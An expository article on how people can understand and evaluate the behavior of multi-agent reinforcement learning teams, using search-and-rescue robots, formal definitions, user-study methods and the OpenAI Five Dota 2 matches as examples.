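# Explaining the Behavior of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems to Human Observers

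## How groups of AI agents learn to act together

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its applications include fleets of warehouse robots, self-driving cars at busy junctions, electronic markets and video games. The agents begin by acting at random, receive numerical rewards for the results, and gradually shift toward actions that bring more reward. Nobody writes down the rules they end up following, so even when a team becomes very good at its job, the people around it may have to work out what it is doing from its visible behavior alone.

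Methods for explaining multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) systems serve human observers, meaning people who watch or supervise the agents but did not design their behavior. An observer might be an emergency worker directing rescue robots or a warehouse manager who has to decide whether to step in.

### Agents, observations, actions and rewards

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an agent as an entity that receives information about the state of its environment and chooses actions to influence that state. The state is the complete description of the environment at one moment. An observation is the information about the state that a particular agent receives, which may be incomplete or noisy. A reward is a number that an agent receives after acting. A policy is a function that maps the agent's current observation, and possibly earlier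 ones, to an action or to a probability for each possible action. Training changes the policy to increase the return, the sum of rewards over time.

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes a small search-and-rescue task with all of these elements. One aerial robot and two ground robots move around a grid. Rescuing the victim requires the aerial robot and one ground robot, and removing an obstacle requires both ground robots. Any robot can fight the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it. A robot detects a task only from a neighboring square, so it observes only a small part of the map. Robots that complete a task together share the reward.

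In the most probable sequence under the policy that Boggess and colleagues examined, the aerial robot and the second ground robot first rescue the victim. The two ground robots then remove the obstacle, and the aerial robot fights the fire. An observer might wonder why the second ground robot, and not the first, went to the victim, since the rules allow either.

An even smaller example is useful for checking definitions by hand. Two robots stand beside a heavy object, and each can push or wait. They receive a reward of 1 if both push and 0 otherwise.

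| | Robot 2 pushes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 pushes** | 1 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 0 | 0 |

### The Markov game and the joint policy

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, includes only one learner and treats any other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behavior. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to several agents that all adapt, and worked out the case of two agents with opposed goals. The essay *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* traces Markov games to the "stochastic games" that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, and both names remain in use.

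A Markov game consists of a set of n agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a starting distribution over states, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). The transition function gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the current state is s and the agents take actions a₁ to aₙ. In each round, all the agents choose actions at the same time, and these together form a joint action. The environment then moves to a new state, and each agent receives its reward and a new observation. The game is called "Markov" because, given the current state and joint action, earlier history does not affect what happens next.

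Teams differ from single agents because the transition function T takes all the agents' actions together. If one ground robot works on the obstacle, the next state depends on whether the other ground robot is working on it too, so the effect of the first robot's action is undefined unless the second robot's action is also specified.

In the strict version of the model, every agent sees the whole state. Many papers, including *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), also use the name for games with private observations. When observations are partial and all agents share one reward, the game is called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

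Training produces a joint policy, a rule that gives the probability of each combination of the agents' actions in each situation s. If one controller directs all the agents, the rule can be any function π(a₁, …, aₙ | s). If each agent acts by itself, the joint policy is a product of local policies, π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ), where hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far.

The product form restricts how agents can coordinate. Suppose both robots at the heavy object push half the time. If each decides independently, they push together a quarter of the time and earn an average of 0.25 per attempt. A single controller could flip one coin for both, so that they push together half the time and otherwise wait together, earning an average of 0.5. An observer who watched only one of the robots would see the same behavior in both cases.

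For a team with a shared reward, the best joint policy is the one with the highest expected return. When agents have different rewards, researchers usually look for an equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. For example, if two robots must push together to earn a reward, always waiting is an equilibrium because a robot that starts pushing alone still earns 0.

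### Value estimates

Most MARL methods learn a forecast of reward alongside the policy, or derive the policy from the forecast. The Q-value of a joint action is the total future reward that the team can expect if it takes that joint action now and follows a given joint policy from then on. For a shared reward and a fully visible state,

Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V π(s′)],

where a is the joint action, R is the immediate reward, V π(s′) is the expected return from the next state onward under policy π, E averages over the possible next states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. At the heavy object nothing follows the first choice, so Q is 1 for the joint push and 0 for everything else.

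Agents do not have this formula's ingredients and must estimate Q from experience. In Q-learning, a classic method that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for both single agents and teams, each new experience moves the old estimate part of the way toward a better-informed one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

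Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is taken over the next joint actions a′, and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.5 and an initial estimate of 0, the estimate for the joint push rises to 0.5 after the first success, then to 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1.

A robot can also keep an estimate for its own actions only. That number is harder to interpret than it looks, because it averages over whatever the other agents happened to do during training. If robot 2 pushed on 30 percent of attempts, robot 1's estimate for pushing settles near 0.3. Someone who read 0.3 off a screen might conclude that pushing is a poor idea. It is the best action available, and the low number reflects the partner. If the partner later learns to push every time, the same action in the same place rises to 1. (Value factorization, a popular family of methods, builds the team's estimate out of one estimate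 per agent.)

### Who has which information, and when

MARL methods differ in how much the agents share during training and during execution. Amato distinguishes three arrangements.

In centralized training and execution, a single controller receives all the agents' observations and chooses all their actions, both during training and afterwards. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, controls all its units this way. Centralized execution makes coordination easy because the same controller sends both the aerial robot and the ground robot to the victim. But it needs fast, reliable communication and becomes unwieldy as agents are added.

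Centralized training with decentralized execution is the most common arrangement. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use all observations, all actions, and even the true state of the environment. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. In one widespread version, every agent has two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and it takes only the agent's own observations as input. The critic estimates values, and its input can include the observations and actions of the whole team. Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic's estimate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, notes that the critic can use information the agents will lack later because the critic isn't needed after training.

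That division affects which explanations are correct. Suppose the critic gave a ground robot's move a high estimate because its inputs included the victim's location. If the victim was outside the robot's own field of detection, it would be wrong to tell an observer that the robot moved because a victim was nearby. The victim's location shaped the policy during training, through the critic, but the robot was not responding to it when it moved.

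In fully decentralized learning, agents have no shared training phase. Each agent learns from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Agents have to learn this way when there is no simulator or central system in which to train them together. Because the other agents are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. Amato writes that independent Q-learning may fail to converge for this reason but often performs well anyway.

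An observer who meets the team only after training will find one local policy per agent and no overall plan that relates them, much the same whether the training was shared or separate. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that such agents also act without a common clock, so even the order of events can be uncertain. For example, the aerial robot's log might list the victim and then the fire, the second ground robot's log the victim and then the obstacle, and the first ground robot's log only the obstacle. The victim clearly came first. The logs don't show whether the obstacle or the fire came next, but the map shows that the obstacle blocks the way to the fire, so the obstacle must have come second.

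### Why a trained team is hard to read

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which is one obstacle to learning. If each search-and-rescue robot has five actions, such as moving in four directions and working on a task, three robots have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint actions in every state. Nine robots have 5⁹, or about 2 million. Albrecht and colleagues report that MARL research still commonly uses between 2 and 10 agents, partly for this reason.

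The number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents only when each new agent brings its own actions. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* gives the counterexample of a power plant with 1,000 control settings, where dividing the settings among more agents doesn't change the total number of combinations. The number does grow exponentially for robots that each have a body to move, and for most of the teams that people have tried to explain.

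Agents with memory have far more possible policies, because a policy that depends on past observations must specify an action for every possible history. An agent with five actions, two possible observations and three decisions to make can have any of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories before its decisions, which allows 5⁷ = 78,125 deterministic policies. Three such agents have about 477 trillion joint policies. Amato notes that the difficulty of finding the best one is essentially doubly exponential in the worst case.

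A trained team uses only one of these joint policies and visits only some of the possible states, but that policy can still be too complex for people to understand. In the search-and-rescue task, Boggess and colleagues (2022) reduced the state to six true-or-false features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim, and recorded which transitions occurred. The simplified model still had 63 states and 577 transitions, which they considered too complex.

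An observer cannot read a learned policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network, and what it has learned is spread over thousands to millions of numerical parameters, according to Milani and colleagues. No single parameter stands for a rule such as "help with the victim before going to the obstacle." Agents with memory also compress their history into a list of numbers that changes at every step. Running the network on an observation shows which action it outputs, but only for that observation.

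Agents can also learn arbitrary conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. They pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both swerve to their own right. Both choices earn the same reward, so chance events in training determine which one a pair learns. Robots from separate training runs crash half the time when they meet. Amato explains that separate value estimates don't help, because each robot may rate left and right equally, and its own ratings don't show which combinations work. An explanation of why a robot swerved left has to mention its partner and chance events in training, because no fact about the road explains the choice.

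Such conventions can account for a large share of a team's success. Researchers measure this by comparing self-play, in which agents work with their training partners, to cross-play, in which they work with agents from another run of the same training method. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results for Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. On one kitchen layout, agents trained by self-play scored 172 with their training partners and 36 in cross-play. On four of the six layouts, the average cross-play score was below zero.

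Agents can work well together without developing opaque habits. Chirra and colleagues had large language models write the agents' policies as program code, test them in self-play and revise them, with the stated aim of cooperating with unfamiliar partners. On the layout where ordinary self-play fell from 172 to 36, policies written by GPT-6 Astra went from 198 to 191. The researchers also required the models to log the hypothesis behind each revision and their reason for keeping or rejecting it. These stated reasons may be incomplete or wrong, but an observer can compare them with the code. Ordinary self-play training gives an observer only the weights and the behavior to examine.

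## What it means to understand a team of agents

An emergency worker watching the three search-and-rescue robots might ask about one action (why the second ground robot went to the victim), one agent's policy (what that robot usually does), the joint policy (how the three robots divide the work) or an outcome (why the fire burned for so long). A correct answer to one of these questions can be useless or misleading as an answer to another.

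*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: an agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a single action. These categories suit a single agent, but in a team, "the policy" could mean one agent's policy or the joint policy. Boggess's 2025 dissertation, *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treats all the actions of a centralized team as a single joint action, but starts from the agents' individual policies when the team is decentralized.

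Outcomes are different again, because they can occur without any agent intending them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on how people explain things to each other, gives the example of a rising crime rate, which nobody intends even though each criminal intends a crime. Similarly, no single robot's policy in the rescue task explains why the fire kept burning. An obstacle blocked the way, clearing it required both ground robots, and one of them was still with the victim.

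People also tend to see intentions in groups. Miller describes experiments in which participants explained why a group of shoppers had come to a store. They cited background facts, such as a sale, when the shoppers were unrelated, but more often cited a shared wish to spend the day together when the shoppers were friends. If people judge robots the same way, an observer who sees two robots arrive at the victim together will probably assume a common plan, even if each robot is following its own local policy.

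### Two robots and two tasks

Suppose two robots each choose task X or task Y, and their choices follow the second column of this table over many runs of the same mission. "XY" means robot 1 takes X and robot 2 takes Y.

| Joint plan | Actual frequency | Frequency if the robots chose independently |
|---|---|---|
| XY | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| YX | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| XX | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| YY | 0 | 0.16 |

Robot 1 takes X in the XY and XX runs, which make up 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 of the total. Robot 2 takes X in the YX and XX runs, also 0.6. So robot 1 usually takes X, and so does robot 2. An observer who combines these two facts will expect both robots to take X, which is the least common of the team's three plans.

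Keeping the exact percentages doesn't help much. An observer who multiplies them gets the third column, where XX is the most likely plan and YY is predicted in about one run in six, although YY never happens. The individual percentages are compatible with XX occurring anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of the time.

The missing fact is about the pair, that whenever one robot takes Y, the other takes X. Robots that choose independently can't keep to that rule, so there must be a central controller or a cue that both robots respond to, such as where they started, and the observer can look for it next.

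Boggess and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem with a baseline display from their user study, which showed the robots' most likely task sequences side by side. They suggest that the display may have misled people, because combining each robot's most likely sequence may not give the team's most likely joint behavior.

### Fidelity, completeness, brevity and persuasiveness

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the trained agents do. It can only be judged relative to a target, such as a single agent or the whole team. "Robot 1 usually does X" and "Robot 2 usually does X" can both be true even when "the robots usually both do X" is false.

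Some technical guarantees of fidelity are weaker than their names suggest. Boggess and colleagues (2022) call their simplified model of a team's behavior "sound" because every transition in it corresponds to at least one recorded decision. By that standard, a report that both robots chose X would be sound, since it happened. Soundness rules out invented behavior, but it doesn't stop an explainer from picking an unusual run.

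Completeness is how much of the target's behavior an explanation covers. An observer who hears only about XY has a true account of 40 percent of the runs. Formal definitions of completeness also need care. In their later paper, Boggess and colleagues summarize a run as a diagram of the order in which the agents finished their tasks. They call the diagram complete if each agent's whole sequence of tasks appears along some path through it. The rescue robots' logs, for instance, don't show whether the obstacle or the fire came after the victim. A diagram that branches at that point is complete under this definition, even though the map determines the order.

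The more complete an explanation is, the longer it tends to be. The table for two robots has four rows, but one for ten robots with two tasks each would need 1,024. Nobody could use a table that size, even if it were perfectly faithful and complete.

Persuasiveness is how readily people accept an explanation, and it can increase even as the explanation becomes less likely to be true. Miller cites a study in which people judged "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" a more probable explanation for a restaurant visit than "Fred was hungry" alone, although two things can't both be true more often than one of them is. Miller also notes that if a system's goal is to win trust, a convincing explanation may serve that goal better than the true cause. A convincing but false explanation is especially risky for someone who has to decide when to overrule a team of robots, because it removes their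 reason to check.

### Contrast and selection

One of the main findings of Miller's review of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science is that people's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened wants to know why P happened rather than Q. P is called the fact and Q the foil. If Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave it closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

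Miller describes three kinds of contrast, all of which apply to robots. An observer can ask why the second ground robot went to the victim rather than the obstacle, why it went when the first ground robot did not, or why it helped the victim early on and cleared the obstacle later. In a team, the foil, or imagined alternative, can also change several agents' actions at once, as in "Why did they split up rather than all go to the victim?"

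A contrastive answer must cite a difference between the fact and the foil. If both ground robots were near the victim, "the victim was nearby" doesn't explain why the second one went instead of the first. The answer might be that the second robot's path was shorter, or that the pair learned an arbitrary convention in training.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which look for a minimal change to the input that would lead to a different outcome, from contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two particular outcomes. The distinction is less clear when only two outcomes are possible. It generally matters for teams, because even two robots with two options each have four joint actions. For example, knowing what would have stopped the robots from choosing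 the joint action XY doesn't show why they chose it over YX.

Miller also finds that people select among causes when they explain an event. A story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident can involve more than 20 events and 30 causes, yet people explain the accident with one or two. They favor abnormal causes. Faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere were both necessary for the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, but the seals seem a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch.

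Selecting only a few causes keeps an explanation short, but it can hide teamwork. The aerial robot takes part in every rescue, so an explainer following human habits would leave it out, just as people leave out oxygen when they explain a fire. It would say, "The ground robot rescued the victim because it detected someone." An observer about to send the aerial robot elsewhere needs to know that it took part in the rescue too.

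Not everyone accepts that explanation is always contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's doubts, including the argument that traditional theories of explanation could accommodate contrasts anyway. Miller also cites philosophers who think a question asked out of plain curiosity may have no hidden foil. A more practical limitation is that Miller deals with everyday explanations of particular events, which suit an observer puzzled by one decision. An observer who has to anticipate the next fifty runs needs something closer to the table of joint plans, although Miller reports that people find statistics unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them.

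### When agents have competing preferences

*AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) proposed a research program for systems that balance the wishes of several people or machines. Suppose a ride-sharing service asks Bob to share a taxi with Alice and drops her off first. The system could tell Bob that her stop adds only five minutes to his trip, or that sharing saves him $10. It could also tell him that Alice teaches at 8 a.m. and would otherwise be late, but that would reveal her schedule to him.

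Kraus and colleagues' other main example is a timetable for two teachers. Bob can teach between 9 and 4, though he would rather finish by 3. Alice can teach between 8 and 2. Each must teach for four hours, and never at the same time as the other. The algorithm gives Alice 8 to 12 and Bob 12 to 4. Kraus and colleagues ask whether Bob should be told that he works past 3 because of Alice's limits. The two teachers need all eight hours between 8 and 4, and Alice can't take the last two, so Bob has to work until 4 in every possible timetable. Withholding Alice's limits would protect her privacy, but Bob wouldn't learn why he has to stay until 4.

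Kraus and colleagues want explanations that increase the user's satisfaction while respecting fairness and privacy. They propose generating several candidates and using a model of people's reactions to pick the most satisfying one. They assume that every candidate is true, which rules out persuading users with false explanations. But this criterion does not favor the explanation that would best help Bob predict the system.

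That may be acceptable for Bob, a customer who mainly needs a reason to accept the ride. A warehouse manager supervising robots has a different need, and robots trained on one shared reward have no competing preferences to reconcile. But such teams also have one of the program's problems, which is that adding agents increases the amount of information irrelevant to any given person and makes the relevant part harder to find.

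### Ways to test understanding

Some measures of explanations involve no people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) represents policies as logical rules and uses the distances between them to detect, among other things, when agents have come to agree. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) warns that automatic measures make it difficult to claim that an explanation is either faithful or intelligible. This seems too strong for faithfulness, at least when the explanation is a model that predicts actions, because a program can count how often the model's predictions differ from the agents' actions. But finding out whether people have understood requires testing people.

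Some tests let people consult the explanation while they answer questions. These tests measure whether people can find and combine the information in it. If the answer key comes from the explanation, the tests can't show whether the explanation is true of the agents. Even with a correct key, participants may just be copying answers from the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanations directly reveal the output that people are supposed to predict.

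Hase and Bansal's own prediction test avoids this. Participants first studied 16 examples of a model's behavior without explanations and predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again, without being able to look back, so they couldn't improve by reading off the answer. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, and participants couldn't succeed by guessing the sensible answer. In a second version, participants saw one case with its explanation and predicted what the model would do after a change to that case. Explanations can also make people's predictions worse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the change in accuracy once people have the explanation, and a negative number means that the explanation misled them.

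When testing whether someone understands a team, the scoring matters as much as the test design. An observer of the X-and-Y robots who always predicts XX is right about each robot 60 percent of the time but about the pair only 20 percent of the time. An observer who always predicts XY is right 50 percent of the time per robot, on average, and 40 percent of the time for the pair. Scoring the robots separately would therefore give the higher mark to the observer who has misunderstood the team.

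Predicting the next move can also be too narrow a test of understanding. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) note that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone could follow each step and still miss the goal. They suggest also asking people to identify the goal, although this requires training several agents with different rewards. They also recommend including a group that receives no explanation, to measure how well people can guess without one.

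Another approach is to ask people to spot a fault. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes a test in which people must find the difference between a model's real output and a corrupted one. For a team, researchers could secretly replace one agent's policy and test whether observers notice. If the X-and-Y robots both turn up at Y, an observer who knows the joint policy will see at once that something has changed. An observer who knows only the individual percentages expects this in 16 percent of runs and has no reason to suspect a fault. The test must also include unaltered teams, because otherwise a person could catch every fault by calling every team faulty.

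Choosing between teams is closer to a decision that a manager might face. A second pair of robots might also take X 60 percent of the time each, but independently. The first pair covers both tasks in 80 percent of runs, while the second would do so in only 48 percent. Descriptions of the individual robots would be the same for both pairs, so they would give the manager no basis for choosing. A correct choice shows that the explanation conveyed a difference relevant to the job, though someone can pick the better team without being able to predict what it will do next.

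Finally, researchers can ask people to rate the explanation. Many use the scales in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The Goodness Checklist is a set of yes-or-no questions for judges who did not build the system. For the Satisfaction Scale, users score eight statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover whether users understand how the system works, whether the explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed, complete and useful for their goals, and whether it shows them how to use the system, how accurate the system is and when to trust it.

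To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 practitioners which statements belonged on it. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, and it does not appear in the final version, so no statement directly penalizes an explanation for being too long. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of familiar technology such as cruise control. The good ones scored higher on average, 42.75 against 30, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test was also fairly easy, because most people know something about cruise control and can notice when an explanation sounds wrong. Someone observing a new team of robots has much less knowledge to check an explanation against.

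Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the feeling of understanding. They warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and they recommend measuring performance separately. Tests with single models and agents support this warning. Hase and Bansal found no sign that ratings predicted how much an explanation helped. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between people's reported understanding and their accuracy in identifying a game-playing agent's goal. Ratings can still indicate whether people would want to use an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers suggest collecting them alongside objective scores, since comparing the two can reveal people who are confident but wrong.

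## What people learned by watching OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents

In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI showed the public OpenAI Five, a team of agents that learned to play the video game Dota 2, and a group of simulated agents that learned to play hide-and-seek. Though old by 2026 standards, they remain useful cases because many people tried to make sense of them, mostly by watching.

Observers can test an interpretation of what a team is doing by using it to predict the team's behavior, or by changing something and seeing whether the behavior changes as expected. An untested interpretation may be true, but it was formed after the fact, and watching the same games again won't show whether it is correct.

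### OpenAI Five and its matches

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned the game over ten months by playing against current and earlier versions of itself. The system used five copies of one neural network, which had about 159 million parameters. Each copy controlled one hero and made about 20,000 decisions per game. The copies received nearly identical observations and pooled part of this information at every step, so the heroes had many shared cues for coordinating. The system could play only 17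 of the game's 117 heroes.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team of very strong players, most of them with professional experience. That month it also lost two of three private games against the professional Team Secret, and both of its games at The International, Dota 2's main championship. From October 2018 on, it won all 12 games against professional teams that Berner and colleagues list. The last two, on April 13, 2019, were against OG, the reigning world champions.

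OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, in an event called the Arena. The system won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play had started. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent.

### Habits that people noticed

Berner and colleagues summarize what human players said about OpenAI Five's style. Early in training, it sought large group fights instead of gathering resources, and it either won quickly or lost slowly. Later versions concentrated resources on the strongest heroes, as human teams do. The final version still moved heroes around the map more often than people would. It also attacked with badly injured heroes when the risk seemed worth taking, and readily used items and slow-recharging abilities that people tend to save.

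Berner and colleagues don't report testing whether spectators could use this list to predict the next game. They call the agents' playing style difficult to analyze rigorously and suspect that it was influenced by their reward design, which rewarded heroes for things like collecting gold as well as for winning. In a small experiment, they rewarded agents only for winning or losing. From watching the games, they judged that these agents played the opening less effectively but still learned to coordinate fights late in the game, so late group fighting, at least, doesn't seem to depend on the extra rewards.

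Programmers scripted some of the behavior that spectators saw in OpenAI Five. Hand-written rules decided which items the heroes bought and the order in which they improved their abilities. The rules used the network's forecast of which heroes would end the game poorest to decide who bought shared items, such as the wards that reveal parts of the map. Human teams traditionally give this job to their poorest heroes, so a spectator who saw a poor hero buying wards might have wrongly concluded that the agents had learned to divide the work as human teams do.

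The developers also interpreted the agents' behavior, and sometimes acted on their interpretations. At one stage they noticed that all five heroes stuck together in a single lane (a main path between the bases). They judged that the agents had settled for quick rewards and were missing resources elsewhere, so they began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalizing those that left. A later comparison of training with and without this measure found little benefit, so it may have been unnecessary.

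OpenAI (2018) describes another case, in which heroes often dropped wards in the direction they seemed to be walking. One part of the network chose locations for both movement and wards. The developers guessed that it was geared mainly toward movement, so they split it in two. OpenAI does not report measurements of ward placement before and after the change, so the diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

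### How professional commentators explain a match

*How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) studied 16 live commentators in recordings of ten professional StarCraft II matches. The players were human, so the study shows how experts explain a game, and only indirectly how they would explain learned agents. The researchers sorted 1,024 explanations by the question or questions each one implicitly answered.

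| Question answered | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 | 58% |
| What could happen? | 376 | 37% |
| How should one play? | 233 | 23% |
| How good was that action? | 112 | 11% |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 | 3% |
| Why didn't the player do something? | 6 | under 1% |

The researchers were surprised that commentators rarely explained "why", because in earlier work users of computer systems had requested that explanation most. They suggest that a knowledgeable audience may not need it, or that commentators don't have time for it. Answering "why" means connecting an earlier event to a later one while new events keep happening. Commentators often gave a general rule instead, such as what a player should build when enemy units approach, and let the audience infer the reason.

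Even experts can't watch everything. One pair missed a base being destroyed because their camera was on a fight elsewhere. Observers face the same problem when a team of five heroes is spread across a map.

The 376 remarks about what could happen include predictions that could be checked against the rest of the match, but Dodge and colleagues classified the remarks without scoring their accuracy. Their counts are therefore good evidence of how experts talk to an audience, but they don't show whether the experts read the players correctly. Commentators are more likely to misread learned agents, because people readily see purpose in behavior and commentators can't assume that the agents think about the game as human players do.

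### The displayed chance of winning

OpenAI showed spectators a running estimate of its team's chance of winning, something human teams can't offer. A small added network computed the estimate from the main network's internal memory. For the last segment of a training game, the training target was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For earlier segments, the target was the network's own estimate at the end of the segment, so information about the result gradually spread to earlier parts of the game.

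The developers also used the estimated chance of winning to choose heroes. They constructed an artificial starting game state for every possible pair of lineups, got the estimate for each, and searched for the best choice at each turn.

In the first game of the August 2018 match, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning was 95 percent after hero selection, although human observers thought the lineups were about even. OpenAI Five won in under 22 minutes. It also won the second game, which began with an estimate of 76.2 percent. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad lineup for OpenAI Five. The estimate started at 2.9 percent and rose as high as 17 percent, but OpenAI Five lost.

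These predictions were made before play began, and the third game was close to an experiment because the audience changed the lineup, and both the estimate and the result changed with it. But three games are too few to show whether teams given a 95 percent chance of winning do win about 95 percent of the time. Testing that would require collecting many games with estimates near 95 percent and counting the wins. Berner and colleagues say the training method gives "a degree of calibration and accuracy" but report no such count.

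Another, less obvious limitation of the estimate is that the network learned it from games between versions of itself. In the first game against OG, the humans' first choice of hero, which The Game Haus (2019) identifies as Earthshaker, raised OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning from 52.8 to 65.1 percent. According to Berner and colleagues, the agents had trouble with the geometry of one of Earthshaker's abilities, so the hero did worse than others in training games. The 12-point jump may therefore have reflected how badly OpenAI Five played Earthshaker. Spectators who took it as evidence that OG had chosen badly would have been assuming that OG played the hero equally badly.

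### The players who found a weakness

OpenAI opened the Arena partly to find out whether people could exploit OpenAI Five with clever strategies. In 2017, people had played more than 1,000 games against an earlier one-on-one bot and found three kinds of trick that worked, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*. One was to lure dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into a chase. Before the Arena, Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find a strategy that OpenAI Five also handled badly.

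Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, winning a total of 42 games. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that one team won three games in a row and another won ten. If those two teams had no other wins, the other 27 shared 29 wins, so nearly all of them won just once.

The team that won ten games in a row relied on split-pushing, where players spread out and attack along different lanes instead of meeting the other team in one large fight, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. OpenAI had switched off learning during the Arena, so human teams faced the same policy every time and could repeat what worked.

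A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so the players' streak is unlikely to be luck. They had found something about OpenAI Five that let them predict the outcome of their own actions, which most of the commentary on its style didn't do. But to tell how much of their success came from the strategy rather than their skill, the same team would have had to play a comparable series with an ordinary strategy.

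It also doesn't show why split-pushing worked. Linking the weakness to OpenAI Five's habit of fighting in large groups is an after-the-fact explanation. A group can defend only one place at a time, but OpenAI Five also moved its heroes around the map unusually often, which should have helped it respond.

### Reading future objectives from the network

GamesBeat reported that after the Arena, OpenAI planned to study how much the system made "macro-level decisions" and how much it relied on opportunistic plays. Observers can't easily tell the difference by watching games. Five heroes may gather at a tower because they have spent the last minute heading there, or because each happened to find a good target nearby.

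Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for evidence inside the network. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to take the internal memory of the network controlling a hero and predict future events, such as whether that hero would help destroy a particular tower. The target for the prediction at step t was

yₜ = max(γ · yₜ₊₁, xₜ),

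where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The target is thus 1 just before the event and shrinks the further away the event is. With steps of 0.133 seconds, it is about 0.78 when the tower will fall in 30 seconds, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. If the tower won't fall, it is 0. A displayed value of 0.61 could therefore mean a certain event a minute away or a doubtful one that is closer, and spectators shouldn't read it as a probability.

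The researchers converted the decoders' outputs into yes-or-no predictions, using a cutoff chosen on 4,000 games, and tested them on 1,000 games of self-play. They measured recall, the share of actual events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of predictions that came true. They plotted both scores as curves without giving exact values. Scores for the team's own objectives peaked around version 10,000, while scores for the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. The researchers' main claim is that OpenAI Five planned objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

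Raiman and colleagues also show moments from the matches against OG, which they picked by hand, though some summary methods automate this. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, the predicted targets included a tower on the left side of the enemy base until an enemy hero came to defend it.

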